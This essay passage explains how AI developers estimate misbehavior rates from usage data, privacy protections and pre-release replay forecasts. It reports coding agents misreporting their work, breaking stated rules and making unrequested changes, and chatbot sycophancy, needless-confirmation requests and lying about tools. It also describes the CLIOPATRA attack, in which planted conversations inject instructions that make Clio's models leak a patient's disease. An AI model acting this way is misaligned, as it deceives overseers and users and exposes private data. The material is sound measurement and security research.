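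Fixed categories give more stable weights than clusters do because their definitions stay the same from month to month. They are also applied to messages rather than conversations, which brings the weights closer to shares of responses. But they can't reveal uses that nobody has listed. The researchers validated their classifiers on WildChat, according to Empirical Economics of AI, an online guide to such studies. Given what happened to the questions in Anthropic's pilot, the classifiers may be less accurate on ChatGPT's traffic than on WildChat.

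OpenAI now publishes usage data regularly under the name Signals.

### An attack on Clio

Clio's protections are heuristic, so nobody can prove a limit on what Clio leaks. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tried to break these protections. They built a local copy of Clio, mixed invented medical conversations with 1,000 real ones from WildChat, and simulated an attacker who knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom and wants to learn the disease.

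The attack exploits the minimum cluster size. If the minimum is 50, the attacker plants 49 conversations that mention the known facts, so that the patient's conversation is likely to join them. If it does, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio keeps it. The planted conversations also contain instructions for the models inside Clio to include the patient's disease in the cluster's description.

When Clio ran on Qwen models, the attacker could confidently name a disease for 65% of the patients. With Claude models, for which Anthropic had designed the prompts, the figure was 17%. At least 98% of these confident answers were right. Larger samples offered some protection. With Claude models, an attacker who knew five symptoms succeeded for 26% of patients when the sample had 1,000 other conversations, 8% when it had 10,000 and 2% when it had 100,000. In this test, the model that did the final audit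 flagged none of the 163 cluster descriptions from which the attacker extracted a disease.

Anthropic acknowledged the general risk when the researchers reported it, but argues in its August 2026 appendix that planting conversations is "extremely difficult in practice". Anthropic reveals a study's dates only afterwards, random sampling must select the planted conversations, and staff review every description before release. It had also commissioned an audit from a lab at Imperial College London, whose testers failed to identify any user in two weeks. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an attacker who learns the details of a study from the outside researchers running it, and that malicious users already send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

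Anthropic seems right that the attack is a poor way to learn about one particular person. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, the attacker needs to plant about 49,000 conversations, and the patient's own conversation still has a 99.9% chance of being left out. But that protection comes from random sampling. Clio's instructions to omit private details and its automated audit, which are meant to catch such leaks, both failed against the attack.

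OpenAI's approach exposes less information to this attack, because its classifiers output only fixed labels. Annamalai and colleagues think an attacker might still learn something by adding planted users to a small group until it passes the threshold, but they haven't tried it.

### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

*Differential privacy* replaces such judgments with a mathematical limit. A procedure is differentially private if adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of any result it might publish. For any two data sets D and D′ that differ by one conversation, and any set of possible results E,

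probability of E with D ≤ e^ε × (probability of E with D′) + δ

The *privacy budget* ε sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, including someone's conversation can make a result at most 4% more likely. If ε is 1, the result can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 10, up to about 22,000 times, which guarantees very little.

Analysts usually add random noise to a count to publish it privately. With ε = 1, the noise typically changes the count by one or two, whether the true count is 100 or 100,000. With ε = 0.04, the noise has a standard deviation of about 35, which hardly affects a count of 100,000 but makes a count of 50 nearly meaningless.

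Google's Urania (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to a system like Clio. It adds noise when placing cluster centers and measuring cluster sizes, and drops clusters whose noisy size is too small. For each sampled conversation, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. Another model then writes each cluster's description using only the most common keywords, not the conversations themselves. The guarantee therefore holds even if a model fails to omit private details as instructed.

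This protection removed much of the detail. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of conversations and measured what share of the topics found by a simplified, non-private Clio it also found. The share was 91% without noise, 72% at the loosest privacy setting (a total ε of about 17) and 8% at the strictest (about 5). The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the loosest setting to 300 at the strictest. Moving from the loosest setting to the next one removed 11% of the descriptions but 36% of the topic coverage, so the researchers suspected that the method systematically excludes some kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

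More data helps because the noise doesn't grow with the sample. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…* (2026), Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues ran Urania on 2.1 million conversations in which people used Google's Gemini to make or edit images. They kept the total ε at or below 0.04 and still obtained roughly 800 clusters. Random sampling probably made this easier, since a conversation that isn't in the sample can't leak. For instance, if each conversation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being sampled, an analysis with an ε of 3.7 for the sample has an ε of 0.04 for the wider population. Even so, the researchers say the noise ruled out precise comparisons of how people worded their requests for different uses.

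Both Google studies limit what their results can reveal about each conversation, not each person. For someone with 50 conversations in the data, the combined limit is 50 times ε.

Newer designs may lose less detail. *CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) has a language model work from broad topics down to narrow ones instead of clustering embeddings, and reports more useful results than earlier private methods, especially under strict privacy. *SHIP* (2026) points out another weakness, that most existing methods publish each attribute separately. If 2% of conversations are long and 0.3% involve a distressed user, the share that are both could be anything from zero to 0.3%, and that combination is what matters in the invented chatbot.

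Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on a version of Urania as well as on Clio. The attacker's confident answers were right only 15% to 51% of the time with ε at 25, depending on the model, and 58% to 100% of the time with ε at 50. Both budgets are far looser than recommended, so the result at 25 is encouraging.

### A map of use and a sample of conversations

All these systems produce a list of context types with each type's share of use. The shares provide usage weights, but the list contains no conversations on which to test a model, so evaluators have to write their own. Anthropic did this for a test of which tasks its model Claude Mythos Preview prefers. Clusters from Clio informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks, according to the *Clio* entry in an online index to the model's system card. An Anthropic employee quoted by the software developer Simon Willison describes a similar process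 for training data, in which staff look at the topics and then hire people to write material on them.

A label such as "advice on ending a relationship" leaves out most of what may affect the model's behavior. Someone writing a test from the label has to invent the conversation that came before the request, and the invented conversation may be easier or harder for the model than the real one.

A *de-identified sample* contains the conversations themselves, with names and other personal details removed. It can be used directly as test material. Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model, as Williams and colleagues did, requires actual text. A random sample also needs no minimum group size. If a context makes up 0.01% of conversations, about 10 of every 100,000 sampled will come from it, even if no analyst has noticed it.

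The details that make a conversation realistic can also reveal who wrote it. *Agentic LLMs as powerful deanonymizers*, a study cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), reports re-identifying participants in interviews that Anthropic conducted. Publishing a map of usage is much safer for a company than publishing a sample of conversations, and the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot received only maps.

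### Small groups and rare contexts

The protections that make a map safe to publish remove small groups, but most misbehavior may happen in rare contexts. In the invented chatbot, long conversations with distressed users are 0.01% of conversations but account for 59% of misbehavior. A study of 250,000 conversations, the size of Anthropic's pilot, would include about 25 of them. If the minimum cluster size were 50, as in Google's image study, a cluster of these conversations would be removed. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so they might instead be grouped under a label such as "relationship advice". Either way, the evaluator would not see the context that causes most of the misbehavior.

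Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but consequential patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Other choices make published maps even less complete. In the pilot, Anthropic's reviewers altered or removed clusters that described how users got around Claude's safeguards. These clusters are an obvious place to look for misbehavior, and they held between 3% and 4.3% of the conversations in each study. Anthropic also plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially, because the testers at Imperial College linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

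One remedy is a larger sample, which lets a company with enough traffic see fairly rare contexts without lowering its minimum. Ten million conversations would include about 1,000 with distressed users, well above a minimum of 50, and would cost less than $5,000 to analyze at Clio's 2024 prices. But a larger sample gives up some of the protection of random sampling, and k-means might still scatter the 1,000 conversations among clusters about debt, divorce and illness.

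The other remedy is a classifier with a category fixed in advance. The company asks a model the same yes-or-no question about every conversation, such as whether the user seems seriously distressed, and adds up the answers. Clio has a tool for this, which Anthropic used to pick out conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections. The conversations don't need to be similar enough to form a cluster, and no model has to describe them, so the output is only a number. Anthropic still withholds numbers below its minimum from outsiders, but differential privacy would be an alternative. With ε = 1, the noise would change a count of 25 by one or two, which is less than the random variation from sampling. Strong privacy therefore reduces accuracy very little when the category is already known, and mainly makes it harder to find categories that nobody has thought of.

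To use a fixed category, the company has to know beforehand that the context exists and matters, and define it clearly enough for a model to recognize. The company also has to know how often the classifier is wrong, because false alarms inflate a rare category's weight just as they inflate a low behavior rate. A classifier with the example grader's error rates would label 0.19% of responses as going to distressed users, nearly double the true 0.1%.

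The marginal rate is still correct if the evaluator measures the conditional rates on the same labeled traffic. About half of the flagged responses would then be ordinary ones with little misbehavior, which lowers the conditional rate enough to offset the inflated weight. This works for any division of the traffic, however poor, if the weights and conditional rates both use it. It fails when the weights come from a usage study and the conditional rates come from written tests, which is the usual reason for needing a map.

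A company can combine the two approaches by clustering with no minimum cluster size, under the restricted access that Anthropic uses for safety runs, and then writing a fixed category for any worrying context it finds. Outsiders who see only the published map can't do this, so they have to trust that the company looked for such contexts.

### Traffic that usage studies leave out

Usage weights can also be wrong because some traffic never enters the study. The Clio paper's results exclude business accounts, traffic through Claude's programming interface (API), and organizations whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. Anthropic's 2026 pilot also left out business and API traffic, and its sample from the coding tool Claude Code covered only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve models. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* counts only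 users over 18 in its usage shares. The replay study by Williams and colleagues made many exclusions, including temporary chats.

The Google image study left out conversations that fit none of its categories or contained too little information to classify. This makes sense for comparing known uses, but an evaluator who wanted usage weights would lose the conversations that don't fit the existing list.

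These exclusions can bias the marginal rate in either direction. Suppose the invented chatbot's weights describe only consumer use, and an equal number of responses go to business software, where 95% of use is coding help, 5% is everyday questions and nobody is in distress. If the conditional rates are the same, business traffic has a rate of about 1.05 per 100,000, which makes the rate for all use 2.2, compared with 3.4 for consumer use alone. Leaving out businesses would exaggerate how often the model misbehaves. The conditional rates may also differ between consumer and business use, since a business can give the model its own instructions and tools.

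Excluding temporary chats may have the opposite effect, because people might well choose them for subjects they don't want saved, although that is a guess. If temporary chats were 2% of responses and distressed users were ten times as common there, including them would raise the chatbot's rate from 3.4 to about 3.8. Users who refuse to share their data may also differ from those who agree, and excluding teenagers leaves out any risks specific to them.

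A company usually knows how much traffic it has excluded, even if it can't read that traffic. Publishing the excluded share would help readers judge how far the weights could be off. If a study leaves out 2% of responses, the rate of misbehavior among them would have to be more than 50 times the measured rate to double the overall rate. If it leaves out half, a rate three times the measured one would double the overall rate.

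## Behavior rates in live traffic, overall and by context

A company that uses a model to label conversations by topic can also use it to grade how the chatbot behaved in each one. The company can then calculate how often a behavior occurs, overall and within each topic, directly from the grades, without writing test prompts based on the labels. Since late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have published figures from graded traffic.

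### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, undermine the user's own judgment. Models graded about 1.5 million of these conversations, all from one week of December 2025. The paper considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

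A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values. The researchers therefore measured *disempowerment potential*, which means that a conversation is of a kind that could have one of these effects. They compare it to seeing a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient understands about it. That creates the potential for disempowerment even if the doctor acts entirely in the patient's interest. The study covers three kinds:

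- *Reality distortion potential*: the chatbot may distort what the user believes. In severe cases it confirms a delusion or supplies made-up information, for example by answering "CONFIRMED" when a user suspects that intelligence services are following them.
- *Value judgment distortion potential*: the user hands moral judgments over to the chatbot. In one group of severe cases, people asked again and again whether a partner was manipulative and accepted each verdict.
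- *Action distortion potential*: the user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values. In one group of severe cases, people had the chatbot write every message to a romantic interest, sent the messages more or less unchanged, and came back for the next one.

The last two definitions describe the user at least as much as the model. If Claude writes the same love letter for two people, and only one of them also relies on Claude for everything else, only that person's conversation counts as severe. The rates could therefore rise because people rely on Claude more, even if its propensities stay the same.

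Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first removed conversations that had almost no relevance, such as purely technical ones, or in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233 conversations, or about 7% of the sample. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on all three scales. The table gives the results as shares of all 1.5 million conversations. Its mild and moderate figures come from the chart description in Anthropic's summary of the study.

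| Disempowerment potential | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The severe rates correspond to roughly 1,100, 700 and 250 conversations in the sample. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

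I would trust some of these numbers much more than others.

 

To check the grader, a person labeled 50 conversations on seven scales, the three above and four others described below. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That agreement is enough to establish that severe cases are much rarer than mild ones, but not to estimate the severe rate for action distortion precisely. Moderate cases of it outnumber severe ones by about 50 to 1, so if Opus had wrongly upgraded 2% of the moderate cases, those errors could account for the entire severe rate. The screening stage is a smaller concern. In a test on conversations that users had rated, the screen removed about 12% of those with moderate or severe potential. If it removed the same share in ordinary traffic, the true rates would be about 13% higher than measured.

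The published rates also average over several models, so they don't describe any single one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 handled about 62% of conversations that week, Haiku 4.5 about 22% and Opus 4.5 about 13%.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, the user appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, the user had acted on Claude's advice or sent a message it drafted, and showed signs of regret. These rates are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell Claude. The researchers also graded each conversation separately, so they could not connect advice given in one conversation with regret expressed in a later one. They suggest interviewing users and following them across conversations, which would help with both problems.

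### Which topics supply the cases

Disempowerment potential varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those about society and culture and 5% of those about healthcare and wellness. The rate was close to zero for software development, which came up in about 40% of conversations. Anthropic's description of the same chart gives higher rates for the first three topics (9.5%, 6.2% and 5.6%), so these figures are approximate.

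The published figures are not enough to calculate exactly what share of all cases comes from the three high-rate topics. One conversation can count under several topics, since the five most common add up to about 135% of conversations. Anthropic's description gives the share of each high-rate topic only as "under about 8%".

Rough limits are still possible. About 13,200 conversations, or 0.9% of the sample, had moderate or severe action distortion potential. The rates for all three kinds add up to 1.9%, but some conversations may have had more than one kind, so the overall rate is between 0.9% and 1.9%. If 8% of conversations were about relationships, the most the chart description allows, cases there would make up 0.64% of all conversations, or between a third and three quarters of all cases. If only 4% were, cases there would make up 0.32% of all conversations, about the same as business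 and finance, which had a rate of only 1.2% but came up in 26% of conversations. The risk to a user is clearly much higher in conversations about relationships, but most cases may occur elsewhere.

Sharma and colleagues also graded four *amplifying factors*, conditions that might make disempowerment more likely but aren't disempowering in themselves. Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. Severe emotional attachment to the chatbot appeared in 1 in 1,200, severe dependency on it in 1 in 2,500, and severe *authority projection*, in which users treat the chatbot as a master or a god, in 1 in 3,900. Disempowerment potential generally became more common as each factor became more severe. Attachment and authority projection were most strongly associated with signs of actual harm.

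These associations don't establish that vulnerability leads to disempowerment. A long conversation in which a chatbot confirms someone's fears could also make that person more vulnerable. The same model rated the factors and the outcomes from the same transcript, so one misreading could raise both ratings. For instance, one group of "moderately vulnerable" users turned out to be writing long roleplays about fictional characters in crisis.

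### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is narrower but allows the calculation by topic. It examined sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) when people ask Claude what they should do in their own lives. The researchers filtered a random sample of a million conversations for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier identified roughly 38,000 of these as requests for guidance, and another judged whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, and kept its praise in proportion.

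Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the guidance conversations. The rate was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. Each conversation in the study has only one topic. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so sycophantic conversations about relationships were 3% of the total (25% of 12%), or about a third of all sycophantic conversations. The rate for all other topics together was about 7%.

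Sycophantic answers made up a larger share of conversations about spirituality than of those about relationships, but relationships produced more cases in total, and Anthropic focused new training there. That is a sensible way to reduce the number of cases, but it is less helpful to people asking about spiritual experiences, who faced the higher rate.

Here too, the rate depends on the denominator. Guidance made up only 6% of the sampled conversations, so sycophantic guidance occurred in about 0.5% of the whole sample. A journalist could accurately quote 38%, 25%, 9% or 0.5% from the same study. Claude's overall rate of sycophancy could be higher than 0.5%, because the study didn't grade the other 94% of conversations, where Claude might have praised a bad business plan or a buggy program.

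Anthropic suggests that Claude is more often sycophantic in relationship conversations because users push back more. They did so in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% for other topics, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. But the extra pushback can't explain much of the gap by itself, because at those rates it would add only about half a percentage point of sycophancy, and relationship conversations are about 18 points above other topics. Either pushback has a much stronger effect in relationship conversations, or something else matters more, such as users describing only one side of a quarrel.

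Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Anthropic measured this with a stress test built from conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, so the result doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary use. Anthropic also says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training data, because many other things changed between the two models.

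### Users, messages and hard cases at OpenAI

The Anthropic studies count conversations, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counts both users and messages. It estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

A user can count as affected for the week because of a few messages among many ordinary ones. If affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs, and if they send twice as many, about one in fourteen does. The share of users better estimates how many people may need help. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% is at least 560,000 people.

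The table also includes results from OpenAI's hard-case tests, each with more than 1,000 conversations. A failure is a response that doesn't fully comply with OpenAI's guidelines. The last column gives OpenAI's estimate of how much the rate of such responses fell in production traffic after it updated its GPT-5 model in October 2025.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Failures on hard cases, earlier GPT-5 | Failures on hard cases, updated GPT-5 | Estimated fall in traffic |
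|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 73% | 8% | 65% |
| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 23% | 9% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | 50% | 3% | about 80% |

The two shares in the suicide row aren't directly comparable. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

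For psychosis and mania, multiplying the columns (8% of 0.01%) gives 0.8 bad responses per 100,000 messages, which is probably higher than the real figure. The 8% comes from a stress test, and OpenAI warns that its error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI has not published what is needed to calculate the real figure. It gives the fall in the rate of bad responses in live traffic only as a percentage, and a 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

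The hard cases didn't precisely predict the size of the improvement either. Failures on them fell by 89% for psychosis and mania, compared with an estimated 65% in traffic, and by 94% for emotional reliance, compared with an estimated 80% or so. For suicide and self-harm, failures fell by 61% on the hard cases and 65% in traffic. The tests correctly showed the direction of change for all three, which is most of what a developer needs when deciding whether to release an update.

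OpenAI says its prevalence estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that small differences in measurement matter a great deal for signs this rare. The standard for a good response is also uncertain, since clinicians rating the same responses agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

Counting messages can also miss signs of risk. In a 2026 follow-up, OpenAI notes that these signs can be subtle and spread across many messages. A grader that sees one message at a time may find nothing alarming.

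### Bing's long conversations

A chatbot can get mostly positive ratings and still go badly wrong in long conversations. In February 2023, Microsoft opened a new chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of testers. After the first week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that 71% of ratings of the AI-powered answers were positive. But in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into responses that were unhelpful or had the wrong tone. GeekWire reported that one such user, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, found his conversation so unsettling that he couldn't sleep afterwards.

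Microsoft offered two explanations. Long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft said most users wouldn't encounter the second problem because it took a lot of prompting to provoke.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft limited sessions to five turns, each made up of one question and one reply. It said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Those conversations account for a larger share of all messages, which would be at least 10% if the average conversation had five messages.

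The limit reduced the usage weight of long sessions to zero and did not change the conditional rate. The model was still as likely to go wrong after 15 questions, but nobody could ask it that many in one session. Such a limit is a quick and effective fix when a company knows which context causes the trouble and can do without it. Microsoft could give up long search sessions more easily than a company could turn away distressed users.

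Microsoft never published a rate for the bad responses, so the case is only suggestive evidence of how concentrated they were. Some testers were also deliberately exploring the chatbot's limits, in a few cases for two hours at a time. Ordinary search engine users would probably have had fewer long sessions.

### Coding agents

*Agents*, models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions, have much higher measured failure rates, partly because the studies count milder failures. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied the coding agent that Meta's engineers use. Over five weeks, they sampled about 42,800 *trajectories*, the records of an agent's reasoning, actions and results. Classifiers found at least one kind of misbehavior in 29% of them. The table shows the rate of each kind, overall and for two of the models that ran the agent.

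| Misbehavior | Five-week sample | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Repeated errors when using tools | 14.0% | 11.0% | 11.1% |
| Made changes nobody asked for | 6.6% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

Many of these are failures of ability. An agent that keeps calling a tool with the wrong arguments isn't showing a worrying propensity, although one that edits files it had no reason to touch may be. The 29% is therefore not comparable with the rates for Claude.ai, and it is a poor measure of how often agents do something their users would consider a betrayal of trust.

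This figure is also inexact, because the team required each classifier to be right about only 80% or more of the trajectories it flagged. If a fifth of the flags were wrong, the share of trajectories with real misbehavior would fall to around 23%, not counting any that the classifiers missed.

The differences between the two models, except the one in tool errors, are statistically significant. They are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they could still be due to something other than the models. If engineers gave Opus harder tasks, for example, that might explain its higher rate of loops.

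Nanda and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. They built a system that monitors the agent and sends it a correction when it appears to misbehave, then turned it on for half of production traffic for 15 days. That half had significantly fewer tool failures than the other, and engineers had to step in significantly less often. The two halves should have had much the same mix of tasks and people, so the system very likely caused the difference. Live traffic can therefore provide good evidence about causes, but only if someone changes something for part of it and compares the results.

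Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, looked at agents outside a single company. They collected 20,574 sessions that developers had made public on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and used a model to find places where the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. A second pass rejected nearly half of the records, often because the first model had flagged something as a problem that hadn't bothered the developer. That left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of them.

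The most common type, at 38% of episodes, was breaking a rule that the developer had stated. In 23%, the agent misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early. About nine in ten episodes wasted the developer's effort or reduced their trust but did no irreversible damage. That last figure is uncertain because the model's severity ratings matched those of human experts only 64% of the time.

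These percentages are shares of failures, not failure rates. Broken rules made up 49% of failure episodes when developers ran agents from the command line, compared with 32% inside a code editor. But faulty code made up only 8% of command-line episodes, compared with 23% in editors, so broken rules might take up a larger share on the command line partly because agents there wrote less faulty code. We can't tell from the shares alone whether a command-line session is more likely to include a broken rule.

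Tang and colleagues counted a failure only if the developer objected in the chat, so they missed failures that the developer quietly fixed or never noticed. Meta's classifiers could flag a failure without a complaint, but Meta chose its categories by studying trajectories that engineers had marked with a "dislike", so the categories also came from failures that users had noticed.

### Finding failures that nobody defined in advance

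All the rates above measure behaviors that someone chose in advance to count. The Claude.ai graders looked for three kinds of disempowerment and would have ignored invented legal citations in a contract, however common they were. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a more open-ended search at OpenAI. Models read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allowed it, and looked for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then checked whether ChatGPT had done anything wrong that might explain the change, and grouped the problems by theme.

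Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. In one, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it couldn't do, and the user waited for hours. In another, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT, without checking what the user meant, wrote one that deleted entire rows. This failure would have been hard to spot without the user's complaint, because the request was ambiguous and the code ran.

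These conversations are a good place to look for new problems because their rate is doubled, but most violations probably occur elsewhere. If 5% of conversations involved a worsening mood, and those were twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they would account for only about 10% of the conversations with violations. Sheahan doesn't report either underlying rate, so we can't use the finding to estimate a rate for all traffic.

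The link between mood and misbehavior is also not always causal. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, possibly as part of a romance scam. The search found this case, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch", only because the user's messages to the other person described the user's own distress. ChatGPT hadn't upset anyone.

Some harmful conversations leave the user pleased. Sharma and colleagues also graded more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. Disempowerment potential rose in this sample during 2025, and conversations where it was moderate or severe got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings were below average when users showed regret about something they had done on Claude's advice, but above average when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. A search that starts from unhappy users would tend to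 miss the people who acted on false beliefs.

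## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

Rates measured from live traffic come too late to inform a release decision, because users must already have the model. *Deployment simulation*, the replay method that Williams and colleagues tested on OpenAI's GPT-5 series, estimates these rates before release. The researchers report its failures in as much detail as its successes.

### From old conversations to a forecast

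The method has five steps:

1. The developer draws user messages at random from recent traffic with a deployed model, Y. For each message it keeps the *prefix*, which is the conversation up to and including that message, and discards the rest.
2. The unreleased model, X, writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment as close as possible to the live product.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehavior that aren't yet on the developer's list.
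4. The developer adds any new kinds to the list, fixes a grader prompt for each behavior, and measures how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. If the developer releases X, it runs the same graders on X's real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts.

The researchers write X → Y for model X's responses to prefixes from model Y's traffic. For a given behavior, r(5.4 → 5.2) is the rate when GPT-5.4 responds to prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, and r(5.4) is the rate in GPT-5.4's own traffic after release. The forecast is simply

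r(5.4) ≈ r(5.4 → 5.2)

This formula has no usage weights because a random sample of prefixes already contains each kind of conversation in about its real proportion.

Once the infrastructure exists, covering more situations mostly takes more computing power. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) contrasts this with ordinary evaluations, where staff have to write or collect new prompts for each risk.

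A replay still differs from a real deployment. Model Y wrote the earlier responses, so X takes over a conversation that it might have taken in a different direction. The user also never reacts to X's response. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments that simulated several turns, but this requires simulating the user too, and an unrealistic user could cancel out any benefit.

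### The GPT-5 study and its two baselines

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dated August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic, starting a week after its release, and about 200,000 from each of the others. It covered only the "Thinking" versions of these models, which write out their reasoning (a *chain of thought*) before they respond.

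They forecast the rates of 20 behaviors for GPT-5.4. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, and responses that reinforce a delusion. The other nine mostly concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. GPT-5 Thinking graded each final response, and could also read the chain of thought when grading those nine behaviors.

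GPT-5.4 is the most important test because the researchers fixed their forecasts for it before looking at its rates in real traffic. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, the stress test made of messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. If the new model fails on more of these prompts than the old one, the method predicts that the behavior will become more common. To forecast an actual rate for each of nine categories of disallowed content, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores to their real rates, with both on a log scale. With only three points per line, these forecasts are rough.

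The other baseline assumes no change, so it uses GPT-5.2's rate in real traffic as the forecast for GPT-5.4. It covers all 20 behaviors and takes almost no extra work once a developer measures live rates.

### Predicting whether a rate will rise or fall

The nine stress-test categories and three successions (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2 and 5.2 to 5.4) give 27 cases for comparing the simulation with Challenging Prompts. The table shows how often each predicted the right direction.

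| Size of the real change | Cases | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 (57%) | 9 (64%) |
| All | 27 | 20 (74%) | 16 (59%) |

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the simulation "correctly predicted error trends 92 percent of the time". That figure covers only the 13 large changes. Across all 20 behaviors, including those without a stress test, the simulation correctly predicted 84% of the large changes.

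Three of the stress test's six misses on large changes were ties, because no model from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 failed any of the extremism prompts. The test therefore couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the gap is much smaller, with the simulation scoring 9 out of 10 and the stress test 7 out of 10. But the ties are a real weakness of the stress test, since it missed a rise in extremist content from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 responses between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

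The simulation was wrong about only one large change, in the rate of sexual content from GPT-5.2. It predicted a fall from 56 to 38 per 100,000, but the real rate rose from 53 to 89. The stress test also predicted a fall.

On smaller changes, neither method did much better than a coin flip. This matters little when a rate goes from 11.3 to 11.4, but before release a developer knows only how large the simulated change is, not how large the real one will be. If we sort the 27 cases by the size of the simulated change, using the published rates, the simulation was right in 10 of the 12 cases with a change of at least 1.5-fold, and in 10 of the other 15. So a large simulated change is worth taking seriously, though with somewhat less confidence than the 92% figure would justify.

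### Predicting the rates themselves

Williams and colleagues measure a forecast's accuracy by its *multiplicative error*, the factor by which it differs from the real rate. If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 20 and 5 per 100,000 both have an error of 2. The median error across the series was 1.5, and the forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a log scale across 60 pairs of behavior and model.

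Almost any sensible forecast would correlate with the real rates, because some behaviors are common in every model and others are rare in every model. The simulation's correlation is therefore limited evidence of its accuracy. For the 20 GPT-5.4 behaviors, the published figures give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes the rates didn't change from GPT-5.2. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

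The individual forecasts are more informative. The table shows seven of the 20, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
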